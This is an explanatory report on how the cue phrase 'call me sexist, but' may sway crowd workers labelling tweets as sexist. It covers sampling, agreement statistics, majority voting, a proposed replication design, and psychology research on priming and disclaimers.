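# Cue phrases and their removal in the crowdsourced labelling of sexist and toxic text

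## How crowd workers label text as sexist or toxic

Automatic detection of sexist or toxic text is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program called a classifier assigns each message to a category, such as "sexist" or "not sexist". Platforms use classifiers to help moderators find abuse, and social scientists use them to count it. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled by people, who are called annotators. Many annotators are crowd workers, whom researchers hire through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay a few cents per judgement.

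The categories "toxic" and "sexist" only partly overlap. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the widely used toxicity-scoring tool Perspective, applies "toxic" to rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. A calm statement that women are inferior to men is sexist but may score low on toxicity, and an insult unrelated to anyone's sex is toxic but not sexist.

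Researchers cannot observe sexism directly, unlike the length of a tweet. Social scientists call such an abstract property a construct, and they measure it through something they can record, here the labels. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that annotation should meet the standards of any other measurement, with researchers defining the concept, building an instrument for it, applying the instrument, and then checking whether the results are repeatable and correct. The instrument here includes the instructions, the workers, and the exact text they see.

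### Why researchers search for phrases

Harmful posts are rare, so a random sample consists almost entirely of harmless text. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues drew 30,000 English tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, and their trained annotators found 58 (0.19%) hateful. The average over eight languages was 0.29%. The figure depends on the definition of hate speech. In *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues sampled the same day but also counted attacks on political groups, and found an average of 0.7%.

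At the English rate, a researcher who wanted 1,000 hateful tweets would have to label about 517,000. With five annotators per tweet at six cents each, the terms that Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) offered for labelling sexism in *Call me sexist, but*, this would cost roughly $155,000. Their paper also shows a way to avoid most of that cost. They searched Twitter for the phrase "call me sexist, but", and about 60% of the resulting tweets that they had labelled were sexist. At that rate, 1,000 sexist tweets cost about $500. The comparison is rough because sexism and hate speech are different targets, but a 300-fold difference allows for a large error.

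Keyword sampling means collecting texts by searching for chosen words. Nearly all datasets in the field use some form of enrichment, which raises the share of abusive texts. In *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) estimated that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online talk. They concluded that nearly all of the 63 training datasets they reviewed were radically unrepresentative of such talk.

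When texts are collected by searching for "call me sexist, but", every result contains that phrase, so an annotator who labels a hundred of them reads it a hundred times. Searching for known hate words also misses hateful posts that don't contain them. Rahman and colleagues (2021) measure this in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* with relative coverage, the number of hateful posts without a known hate word as a percentage of the number with one. A dataset restricted to posts with such words scores zero. Their own dataset, which they built without a word filter, scores 14.6%.

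A phrase like "call me sexist, but" is a disclaimer, which speakers use to try to deflect the bad judgement they expect of what follows. It is also a cue phrase, one that signals a harmful message before the reader has judged the rest. A slur can be a cue too, but it is often the offence itself, whereas "call me sexist, but" contains no claim about women.

Researchers can reduce the problem by sampling in other ways. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, combined six techniques, some based on keywords and others on classifier scores. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, chose Arabic YouTube videos by topic and used a language model to pick out comments that looked sexist. They avoided keyword filtering because they thought it mainly catches explicit abuse and skews the data towards the chosen terms. Because a screening model has its own biases,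 they also kept many comments that it had classed as harmless.

### One tweet from search to training set

A search for the phrase "call me sexist, but" would find this invented tweet, "Call me sexist, but I would never let my wife carry the luggage." Projects differ in how they handle the tweet after that. Samory and colleagues describe their procedure in detail, so it is a good one to follow.

Workers see the tweet by itself on a task page, above two lists of options. One list covers content, meaning the opinion the speaker expresses. It includes four kinds of sexist opinion: expectations about how women or men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsement of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism. Workers can also choose "not sexist", or "maybe sexist" if they can't decide without context. The other list covers phrasing, which can be uncivil and sexist,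 uncivil but not sexist, or civil. A tweet counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

The labelling page is based on a codebook, which defines each option and gives examples. Samory and colleagues derived the content categories from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes, so that the labels would rest on an established account of sexism. Their workers had to be in the United States, have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and label four out of five test sentences correctly. The test was meant to exclude people with overly subjective notions of sexism. It was much less demanding than the 200-entry screening task set by Kirk and colleagues, who chose trained annotators over crowd workers after pilot experiments showed a marked difference in quality.

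Five workers judge the luggage tweet. Three see an expectation about how women should be treated and pick the behavioural category, while two see a courteous husband and pick "not sexist". All five find the phrasing civil. Three votes out of five decide the label, so the tweet enters the training set with the single label "sexist". The set omits the two dissenting votes, so a classifier trained on it can't learn from them. Bazaid and Zubiaga used three annotators per comment and found such splits on 34.1% of comments.

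(On the actual task page the tweet would have started at "I would never let". Samory and colleagues deleted the phrase before the main annotation, because a pilot study had persuaded them that it swayed the workers. The example keeps it, as a keyword-sampled dataset does if nobody intervenes.)

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for misogynistic hate speech, and the workers spent only about 14 seconds on each. In separate interviews, nine workers constantly brought up money. Requesters can refuse to pay for work they dislike, and several workers said they followed the instructions even when they privately disagreed. One said, "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to". A worker whose pay depends on the requester's approval has reason to look for signs of the answer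 the requester expects, and may take the word "sexist" at the start of a tweet as one.

### What kappa measures

Researchers usually report how far their annotators agreed. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who clicked at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa is a family of measures that correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

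Suppose two annotators label the same 100 tweets. They agree that 40 are sexist and 40 are not, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator labelling 10 of those "sexist". Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator used "sexist" half the time, so labelling at random at those rates would produce agreement of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

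Correcting for chance agreement has a large effect when one label is rare. If two annotators agree on "sexist" for 2 tweets and on "not sexist" for 90, and disagree on another 8, with each calling 4 of those sexist, they agree 92% of the time. But because each labels 94 of the 100 tweets "not sexist", they would agree about 89% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. Tonneau and colleagues found the same pattern with scam tweets, where raw agreement exceeded 97% while kappa averaged 0.25 across languages, partly because scams are rare and partly because they are hard to label consistently.

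Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement, so comparing values between papers can mislead. Samory and colleagues report 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing, using Randolph's version, which fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. With two options, that version gives 0.60 for the first example above and 0.84 for the second. Bazaid and Zubiaga report 0.53 using Fleiss' version, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators used each label. These figures don't show that the American crowd workers were more consistent.

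A worse limitation of kappa for this subject is that annotators can agree because they all make the same mistake. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence that labels are correct. A cue phrase may well cause such a shared mistake. If each annotator, working independently, has an even chance of labelling borderline tweets "sexist", two annotators agree half the time and Randolph's kappa is 0. If a cue phrase raises everyone's chance to 80%, agreement rises to 68% and kappa to 0.36. The labels look more reliable, but kappa doesn't show whether they have become more or less accurate.

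Majority voting can also amplify the effect of a cue phrase. If a phrase raises each annotator's chance of labelling a tweet sexist from 40% to 60%, the chance that at least three out of five do so rises from 32% to 68%. When almost everyone judges a tweet the same way, a moderate effect rarely changes the majority label, so any damage is mainly to the labels of borderline tweets.

### Three meanings of a changed label

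In this report, the priming effect is the change in the share of "harmful" labels a text receives when annotators see it with a cue rather than without. Suppose that two of the five workers would call the luggage tweet sexist without its opening phrase, and three would with it. That one changed answer switches the majority label to sexist. Such a change can be interpreted in different ways.

A worker who labels a text as sexist after catching the word "sexist" in the first line may be making a careless error. Annotation managers told Harvey and colleagues about annotators who label by keyword instead of reading. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on annotator disagreement, uses "error" only for labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, and not for real differences of judgement. A worker who had made such an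 error would presumably take the label back after a second, slower look.

The phrase may instead have shifted the worker's threshold for calling a text sexist. He understands the sentence about a man insisting on carrying the bags just as he would have without the phrase. But he was undecided whether this was enough to count as sexist, and seeing the word "sexist" leads him to decide that it is. Bazaid and Zubiaga's results make it plausible that thresholds differ from person to person. Their three Moroccan annotators judged the same 2,325 comments, and each labelled between 33% and 55% of them sexist. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since all the annotators in the study got at least 95% of the hidden test items right. However, the test items were clear cases, so these scores are weak evidence of how the annotators judged borderline comments. A difference between people also doesn't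 prove that a phrase can move one person's threshold.

Alternatively, the worker may have understood the message differently. "I would never let my wife carry the luggage" could come from a man whose wife has a bad back. Someone who prefaces it with "call me sexist, but" expects an objection, and probably means something more general about what women can or should do. In that case, the worker has applied the same standard to what she sees as a different statement.

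A tally of labels does not distinguish these cases, because each adds one vote for "sexist". Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical vocabulary that helps up to a point. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives to text *j* on occasion *t* reflects a true value plus three kinds of error:

label = μ(*j*) + β(*j*) + ρ(*i*) + σ(*i*, *j*, *t*)

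Here μ is the true value for the text, β is error that stems from the text itself, such as ambiguity, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is a momentary slip. For subjective tasks they add a term for annotators who sincerely read the same text differently. This still doesn't clearly separate threshold from understanding, because they list strict and lenient labelling styles under stable tendencies but illustrate different readings with two people who have different thresholds for offence. To separate the components they needed unusually rich data, in which four annotators wrote down their reasons for labelling logical inference between sentences and reassessed those reasons two months later. Ordinary sexism datasets contain no such written reasons or reassessments.

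In the model, a phrase that pushes all annotators in the same direction is a feature of the text, so its effect belongs in either μ or β. If the effect belongs in β, the phrase distorts the measurement, and researchers should remove it before anyone labels the tweet. If it belongs in μ, the phrase makes the tweet itself more sexist, and deleting it changes what researchers are trying to measure.

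The same difficulty arises in annotation projects unrelated to sexism. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had to decide whether to remove formatting code from websites' terms of service before asking crowd workers to rate their clarity. The code made the text hard to read, but removing it risked losing the bold type and font sizes, which affect how clear a document is. The corresponding question for "call me sexist, but" is whether the phrase biases annotators or is part of what they should judge.

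## The "call me sexist, but" pilot study and dataset

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) deleted "call me sexist, but" before the main annotation because of a pilot study. They described the pilot in a single sentence in *Unsex me here*, the first version of the paper they later renamed after the phrase. The pilot appears to be the only direct evidence about this phrase.

### How the team collected the tweets

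The five researchers worked at GESIS, a social science institute in Cologne. They were relabelling two older sets of tweets, one of hostile sexism and one of "benevolent" sexism, which means flattering remarks that imply women are weak and need protection. They also wanted tweets from a different period, gathered in a different way, so they searched Twitter for "call me sexist, but", with or without the comma, and got 3,826 tweets from 2008 to 2019. GESIS explains in its catalogue entry for the data that they chose the phrase because some users signal a potentially sexist comment with it, and it "arguably serves as a disclaimer for sexist opinions".

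The search could find only tweets that were still on Twitter. Fröhling, Sen and Soldner documented the dataset as a worked example for *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a template for recording how researchers gather data from online platforms. They point out that Twitter removes some sexist tweets and suspends some of the people who post them, and that other people delete their tweets after a backlash. The most offensive tweets were probably the most likely to disappear, so those that remained may be milder than the full set.

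They also describe the phrase as something of a meme, which some users posted ironically or to provoke a reaction. An invented example of an ironic tweet is "Call me sexist, but I think my sister should earn as much as I do." An annotator who took the opening at face value and skimmed the rest would wrongly label it sexist.

### What the pilot found

Samory and colleagues report a "statistically significant priming effect". They say that annotators who took the phrase for a disclaimer tended to presume the rest of the tweet sexist "by default", and that this tendency was weaker when the phrase was missing. The wording is the same in the 2020 version and the May 2021 conference paper. They do not report the number of workers or tweets, the effect size, the statistical test or the design of the comparison in either version.

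The accompanying material does not supply the missing details. GESIS does not mention the pilot in its catalogue entry or in its blog post *The “Call Me Sexist But” Dataset* (2021). Samory and colleagues describe the mturk_task folder in the code repository as the files for their Mechanical Turk task. They don't mention a pilot there, but anyone hoping to reconstruct it would start with that folder.

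The missing numbers matter because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough. Significance means only that a gap as large as the observed one would rarely arise by chance, by convention less than 5% of the time, if the phrase made no difference. Suppose workers call about 60% of the tweets sexist. With 1,000 independent judgements of each version, a gap of about 4 percentage points would be significant. With 50 of each, the gap would have to be about 19 points. Pilots are usually small, so the observed gap may well have been large. But a small study that reaches significance also tends to overstate the effect, because only samples that happen to show a big gap reach significance.

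Whether the difference is statistically significant also depends on the test used. If ten workers each labelled 20 tweets, a simple test would treat their answers as 200 independent judgements and find significance too often, because a few lenient or strict workers could account for much of the difference.

The words "more so than if the phrase were not there" suggest that workers judged the same tweets with and without the phrase. If they judged different tweets, some of the gap could come from differences between the tweets. If the same workers saw both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

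The claim that annotators assume sexism "by default" is about their reasoning, and a comparison of labels can't establish it. As with the luggage tweet, annotators may instead have applied a stricter threshold or understood the message differently. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would have needed something like reading times or written reasons.

The result is still plausible. The team had to decide whether to leave three or four words in their tweets, not establish a finding about psychology, and for that decision the direction of the effect mattered more than its size. They also had no obvious interest in finding an effect. The pilot gives reasonable grounds for believing that the phrase pushed their workers towards the label "sexist", but almost no help in judging how strongly it did so.

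Some later accounts make the evidence sound firmer. *Gender Bias in Text* (2022), a paper on labelled datasets and word lists for detecting gender bias, describes the pilot in its overview of earlier work but adds no new evidence about the phrase. Fröhling, Sen and Soldner write that annotators "have been shown" to be more likely to consider a tweet sexist when it contains the phrase, and Fröhling (2025) repeats the statement in *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, a tutorial on the template. Neither document includes a figure from the pilot, and Sen was on the original team, so both repeat one result.

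No one seems to have published a replication of the pilot study by late 2026. Researchers have reused the dataset for other purposes. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, condensed tweets from the dataset into German statements and asked eight language models whether they agreed. The models gave sexist answers at most 7% of the time in any category. Such a study doesn't compare human annotators who see a tweet with the phrase to others who see it without.

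### What workers made of the stripped tweets

After removing the phrase, the team had workers label 1,280 of the 3,826 tweets. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each tweet using the procedure already described. Fröhling, Sen and Soldner add that the workers first trained on examples and counterexamples for each option. They then had one attempt at the qualification test.

*People Make Better Edits* (2023), a study of rewritten posts, includes instructions that distinguish a message's content from its phrasing, which are easy to confuse when the message is rude. The instructions treat an obscene insult to someone called Jane as offensive but not clearly sexist, because nothing connects the hostility to her being a woman. They classify a bartender's story about putting on a dress and wig and telling people the costume was "a bad driver" as sexist in content because it relies on a stereotype,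 even though it contains no insult.

That story ends with the hashtag "#dassexist", so anyone who learns the category from it learns from a text that contains its own label. The codebook of Samory and colleagues has a similar problem, because its example of a stereotype is a tweet about women drivers that includes the words "call me sexist or whatever". If the workers saw that example during training, they read a close variant of the cue phrase just before judging tweets from which the team had deleted that phrase.

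At least three of the five workers found 773 of the 1,280 tweets sexist, which is 60%. The team had workers label samples from the older sets with the same codebook, so the shares are comparable:

| Source of the tweets | Tweets labelled | Labelled sexist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 | 60% |
| Older hostile sexism set | 678 | 278 | 41% |
| Older benevolent sexism set | 678 | 183 | 27% |
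| Older set of non-sexist tweets | 678 | 8 | 1% |

The workers never saw the search phrase in these tweets, so the 60% can't be a result of the phrase swaying them. The search did find sexist tweets, mostly stereotypes and comparisons between the sexes, followed by rules about how women or men should behave. The team published no matching figure for the same tweets with the phrase left in, so the size of the priming effect remains unknown.

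Earlier annotators had labelled every tweet in the hostile and benevolent sets sexist, but the new workers disagreed with most of those labels. Samory and colleagues think that the earlier annotators often mistook rudeness for sexism. They also suspect that the hashtag "#adaywithoutwomen" misled people. It appears in a tweet from the benevolent set that mocks feminists, but it sounds like praise of women if one ignores the rest of the tweet. This guess is untested, but it describes the same kind of mistake as the pilot does, in which people rely on a cue in the text instead of reading the whole text.

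To test the workers, the team had them judge 764 statements from psychological questionnaires on sexism, where the right answer was known. The majority was right on 743 (97%). (Fröhling, Sen and Soldner give 86% for what seems to be the same check, without explaining the difference.) Most of the 21 mistakes involved benevolent sexism or sexism against men. The luggage tweet is an example of benevolent sexism, and a worker who isn't sure whether gallantry counts as sexism has more reason to rely on an opening phrase than one who is reading "men are better leaders than women".

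Workers had six options for content and three for phrasing. Across all the texts, kappa was 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing. If the team calculated these kappas over all the options, two workers chose the same content option about 68% of the time and the same phrasing option about 88% of the time. Workers also agreed less about content than about phrasing when labelling just the tweets from the phrase search.

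The team also reports that at least three of the five workers gave the same answer 81% of the time for content, 98.8% for phrasing and 100% for the overall judgement of sexist or not. The last figure would be 100% even if the workers had answered at random, because five people choosing between two options always produce a majority.

The released data contains 790 sexist items from the phrase search, 17 more than the paper reports. It also contains 17 more of the workers' minimal edits of these tweets (small rewrites meant to remove the sexism). The extra items are almost certainly edits that workers still judged sexist, which the team says it discarded. There are 773 sexist original tweets.

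### Why a modest effect matters under majority voting

A short formula gives the size of the amplification that majority voting can cause. Take an invented tweet that each worker has a 45% chance of calling sexist without the phrase and a 60% chance with it. If *p* is the chance for one worker, and the workers decide independently, the chance that at least three of the five say "sexist" is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

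The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four workers, respectively, say "sexist". For *p* = 0.45 the three terms are 0.276, 0.113 and 0.018, which total about 0.41. For *p* = 0.60 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which total about 0.68. A 15-point rise in the probability that each worker says "sexist" therefore raises the probability that the final label is "sexist" by 27 or 28 points.

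The formula gives the same answer even if no worker is unsure. For example, 45% of the available workers might consider the tweet sexist with or without the phrase, and another 15% only with it, as long as the project picks its five workers at random.

Majority voting enlarges a small shift in *p* only when *p* lies between about 0.24 and 0.76, and shrinks it outside that range. If the chance that each worker labels a tweet "sexist" rises from 5% to 10%, the tweet still has less than a 1% chance of getting that label by majority vote. The damage to a dataset therefore depends on how many of its texts are borderline.

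Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, analysed the individual answers for about 5,700 texts from all of the dataset's sources. All five workers agreed on whether a text was sexist in 66% of cases, so about a third of the labels came from a split vote. The share of truly borderline texts is probably well below a third, because even when each worker has a 90% chance of answering "sexist", at least one of the five will answer "not sexist" 41% of the time.

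If 200 tweets in a set of 1,000 were as borderline as the invented one, and the phrase had no effect on the others, the phrase would add about 55 "sexist" labels and raise the sexist share of the dataset by five or six percentage points. That is small compared with the disagreement between old and new labels in the hostile and benevolent sets. But the errors would all be towards "sexist", and they would affect the tweets a classifier needs to learn the boundary from.

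Pandya and colleagues also studied why workers disagreed. An expert examined 100 texts from the dataset with split votes and found a defensible reason for the minority view in 69% of them. Many of these involved compliments, such as a comparison of women to delicate flowers, or slurs that the writer had used casually. Only one person judged which reasons were defensible, though the output of GPT-3.5, a language model, matched the expert's judgement 87% of the time across this sample and one from another sexism dataset. If the 69% figure is roughly right, most split votes reflect real uncertainty about what counts as sexist, and a phrase can tip such a vote even when no worker has been careless.

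The team marked texts as sexist if at least three workers found them sexist "because of either content" or phrasing, but its description does not make clear whether the two kinds of objection were counted together. Suppose two workers object only to the content of a tweet and a third only to its phrasing. Pandya and colleagues count each worker once for either objection, so they label this tweet sexist. If content and phrasing were voted on separately, neither would reach three votes and the tweet would not be labelled sexist. Pandya and colleagues also count "maybe sexist: can't tell without context" as not sexist. The deleted phrase is a piece of context, so seeing it might have changed the answer of a worker who chose "maybe".

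### A test that would measure the effect

A proper test would take a random sample of the tweets, prepare each with and without the phrase, and randomly assign workers to one version or the other. No worker should see both versions of a tweet, since they could guess the purpose of the study and may remember the phrase when judging the version without it.

*Toxicity Detection* (2020) offers a precedent in which two separate groups of crowd workers judged the same comments, one group with the preceding comment in view and the other without. Each group gave three judgements per comment. The researchers warn that an overall difference between the groups may hide the true size of the effect. If a cue makes some texts look worse and others better, the changes partly cancel out, so researchers should also compare the two versions of each tweet.

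A third group of workers should see each tweet with a neutral opening, such as "I was thinking about this today, and", because any opening makes a tweet longer and more conversational and delays its main claim. If the neutral opening raised the share of "sexist" labels as much as the cue phrase did, the word "sexist" would not be the cause. A fourth group could see "call me crazy, but", which is still a disclaimer but doesn't mention sexism. This would help to establish whether workers react to the word "sexist" or to signs that the writer expects an objection.

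The measured effect of the phrase depends on which tweets are tested. Using only borderline tweets, whose labels the phrase is most likely to change, could overstate its effect on ordinary ones. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) used deliberately ambiguous cases in its study of harmful posts, and describes its effect sizes as an upper bound for ordinary material. A random sample avoids this problem, and researchers can still report separately on the tweets that split the annotators' vote.

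It would also be worth adding the phrase to tweets that never had it. A phrase the speaker chose may reveal something about what they meant, so a worker who takes it into account is not necessarily making a mistake. Because a phrase added by a researcher carries no such information, a rise in "sexist" labels for those tweets would show that the phrase can change workers' judgements even when it is not evidence about the speaker.

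The published data would be enough for most of this. Samory and colleagues released the stripped texts without tweet IDs to protect users' privacy, so a replicator could not easily look up the originals. But GESIS describes the tweets as starting with the disclaimer, so putting it back at the front should restore most of them. The stripped texts would also need new labels, because workers gave the existing ones years ago and any difference between old and new labels could come from changes in who works on Mechanical Turk.

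Workers' labels differ enough to hide the effect. In the first phase of their study of misogynistic tweets, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that left-leaning workers marked 29% of tweets as hate speech on average and right-leaning workers 42%. The standard deviation within each group was nearly 20 percentage points. These differences don't disappear when each person labels more tweets, because people are fairly consistent. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, Arabic-speaking annotators repeated their label on 93% of the comments they saw twice.

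The analysis therefore has to allow for both the tweet and the worker. A standard way of doing so is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of "sexist" = *a* + *b*₁ × cue phrase + *b*₂ × neutral phrase + tweet effect + worker effect

The model uses log-odds, a rescaled probability, to keep predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. "Cue phrase" equals 1 if the worker saw "call me sexist, but" and 0 otherwise, and "neutral phrase" works the same way. The tweet effect accounts for how sexist a tweet seems to workers in general, and the worker effect accounts for how readily a person uses the label. *b*₁ is then the effect of the cue phrase compared with no opening, and *b*₁ − *b*₂ is its effect beyond that of a neutral opening. Researchers can also let *b*₁ vary from tweet to tweet to see whether the phrase matters mainly for borderline tweets.

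How many judgements would this take? Suppose the phrase raises the share of "sexist" labels from 60% to 70%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. For independent judgements, the number needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 353

Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.10 is the difference to be detected.

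Real judgements are not independent, because each worker gives several. If every worker labels 20 tweets, and two answers by the same worker have a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgements needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to roughly 1,020. Fifty-one workers could supply these by giving five judgements on each of about 200 tweets. At the six cents per judgement that Samory and colleagues paid, three such groups would cost about $185 before the platform's fees. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about four times as many judgements and cost around $765.

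## Why a disclaimer changes how readers judge what follows

A precise measurement of the priming effect would not show what causes it. The cause matters for cue removal because, if the phrase helps workers understand the speaker, deleting it throws away information.

A worker who reads the luggage tweet, "Call me sexist, but I would never let my wife carry the luggage," sees the word "sexist" first. The word may bring the concept to mind, making it the easiest description to think of when the worker reaches the ambiguous part about the wife. Psychologists call this accessibility. It doesn't depend on who used the word, so seeing it on a poster could have the same effect.

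By the time the worker reaches "but", they may also expect a sexist remark, because people who open this way often go on to make one. A worker who expects one reads the rest of the tweet looking for it. Unlike accessibility, this expectation is about a particular speaker and their next remark.

After reading the whole sentence, the worker can also infer from the phrase that the speaker knew how the remark would sound and made it anyway. The worker might then conclude that he meant it as a general claim about women, or that he was joking.

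The worker may also take the word as a hint that the requester wants the answer "sexist". Psychologists call this experimenter demand, and it can change a label even if the worker's opinion of the tweet stays the same.

### Trait words and later judgements

In *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977) gave 60 Princeton undergraduates two studies that appeared unrelated. In the first, the students named the background colours of slides while keeping a word in memory for eight to ten seconds. Four of the ten memory words were personality traits. Some students got flattering words ("adventurous", "self-confident", "independent", "persistent"), and others unflattering words for much the same behaviour ("reckless", "conceited", "aloof", "stubborn").

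The students then took a supposed reading test about a man called Donald, who had driven a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats and was thinking of crossing the Atlantic in a sailboat. The researchers had chosen these descriptions because participants in a pilot study used flattering and unflattering words for them about equally often.

Ten students from each group then described Donald in their own words. Of those who had memorised flattering words, seven described him mostly positively, one mostly negatively, and two gave an even mix. Among those who had memorised unflattering words, the positive and negative counts were reversed. Of the trait words the students used, 55% were new, such as "daring" instead of "adventurous", so they weren't just repeating what they had memorised.

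Another 20 students memorised equally flattering or unflattering words that didn't fit Donald, such as "neat" or "clumsy", and these had no such effect. A trait word seems to matter only if it could plausibly describe what the reader sees next, so the word "sexist" shouldn't make a tweet about the weather look sexist.

All the students also rated how desirable a person Donald was, from −5 to +5. Immediately after reading, the average was 0.8 among those who had memorised flattering words that fit him and 0.3 among those who had memorised unflattering ones that fit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten to fourteen days later, the averages were 1.0 and −0.8. Higgins and colleagues suggest that people notice a bias in their first description and initially allow for it, but later do not. Crowd workers never return to a tweet after two weeks, so their job is more like the description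 task, where the effect was immediate.

The experiment was also designed to avoid experimenter demand. In earlier work, students liked a new instructor better after the experimenter called him "warm", but they may have just been agreeing with the experimenter. Higgins and colleagues avoided this by hiding the trait words in a separate task. They questioned nine students about the overlap between the tasks and replaced the only one who had noticed it. Labelling a tweet that contains a disclaimer lacks this safeguard, because the worker sees the disclaimer in the text to be judged.

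With ten students in each group, the results are fragile, and many well-known findings from this kind of research have failed to replicate. The most relevant test is the *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, by McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018). In the original study, students rated an ambiguous man, also called Donald, about three points more hostile on a ten-point scale if they had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rather than mostly neutral ones. The replication, with 5,610 participants in 22 laboratories, found a difference of 0.08 points. Srull and Wyer used a different task from Higgins and colleagues but tested the same theory, so this drop makes it hard to trust the size of any early result in this line of work.

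Priming of word recognition has replicated much more reliably. People recognise "nurse" slightly faster after reading "doctor", and researchers have reproduced this kind of result many times. Higgins and colleagues cite a similar finding, that people who had just met "elm", "oak" and "maple" were slower to name the ink colour of the word "tree", because the word was harder to ignore. But reacting to a word a fraction of a second faster or slower is very different from changing an opinion of a person, and these results can't make up for the failed replications.

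There is another reason to doubt that accessibility explains the result of the Cologne pilot. Anyone who labels tweets for sexism reads the word "sexist" in the instructions and answer options, whether or not the tweet contains it. The concept is already on the worker's mind, so one more mention should add little. If the phrase makes a substantial difference, it is probably because the speaker used it.

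### Expecting the worst

El-Alayli, Myers and colleagues (2008) tested disclaimers in the four studies of *I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but*. Speakers who opened an arrogant remark with this phrase seemed more arrogant than speakers who made the same remark without it. The phrase did not raise judgements of arrogance when the remark was harmless. The best supported of the explanations the researchers considered was that naming a fault, even to deny it, leads listeners to expect it.

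The disclaimer had no effect on harmless remarks, which counts against the idea that it makes whatever follows seem worse. This doesn't by itself favour expectation over accessibility, because trait words in the Princeton experiment also had an effect only when they fitted what was being judged.

Some arithmetic shows why an expectation would matter most for ambiguous remarks. By Bayes' rule, a reader who weighs the evidence consistently should conclude

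odds that the tweet is sexist = odds before reading the remark × strength of the remark as evidence

where the strength is how many times likelier such a remark is in a sexist tweet than in one that isn't. Suppose a reader with no warning starts from a 10% chance that a tweet is sexist, and a reader who has seen "call me sexist, but" starts from 60%. The 10% and the strengths below are invented, but 60% is the share of the Cologne team's tweets that workers labelled sexist without seeing the phrase.

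| Remark | Strength as evidence | Conclusion starting from 10% | Conclusion starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1/50 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 18% | 75% |
| Plainly sexist | 200 | 96% | 99.7% |

The phrase multiplies the odds by 13.5 in every row, but only the ambiguous remark's label would change. Finding that a phrase affects only ambiguous remarks is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, because almost any consistent shift in the odds would produce the same pattern.

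The calculation also shows that a worker who expects a sexist remark after this phrase is not necessarily mistaken, because the phrase does predict sexist tweets. Researchers who want to label the remark alone would still have to treat the gap between 18% and 75% as bias.

### Phrases that make a speaker more likeable

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014), in *We'll Be Honest, This Won't Be the Best Article You'll Ever Read*, studied phrases that soften bad news about a product. Linguists call these phrases dispreferred markers because they warn of something the listener would rather not hear. In each of the five experiments, participants read the same praise and criticism with or without such a phrase.

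| Participants | Product | Phrase | Result with phrase | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 259 adults on a US campus | Car | "God bless it" or "bless its heart" | Likeability 0.34 (standardised) | −0.28 |
| 198 Dutch students | iPhone | "I don't want to be difficult, but" or "I still think it's great, but" (in Dutch) | Warmth 5.3 out of 7 | 3.7 |
| 48 US students | Drinks cooler | "Don't get me wrong" | Likeability 5.0 out of 7 | 4.0 |
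| 68 Mechanical Turk workers | Television | "I've got to be honest, though" | Likeability 5.7 out of 7 | 4.4 |
| 125 US students | Watch | "I don't want to be mean, but" | Would pay $136 | Would pay $95 |

Speakers who used a phrase also seemed more credible in the four experiments that measured this. The cooler experiment ruled out length as the reason, because the review with the phrase was 11 words shorter than the one without it. Hamilton and colleagues think readers see the phrase as a courtesy, and as a sign that the speaker is willing to accept social disapproval for being frank.

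These experiments and those of El-Alayli and colleagues found opposite results with similar disclaimers. "I don't mean to sound arrogant" and "I don't want to be mean" both deny a fault, so the form of the disclaimer can't explain the difference. The remarks that follow are a more likely explanation. A warning about a blurry television screen helps the reader and gains the reviewer nothing, whereas a boast serves the person who makes it, so politeness suits the warning but sounds insincere before the boast.

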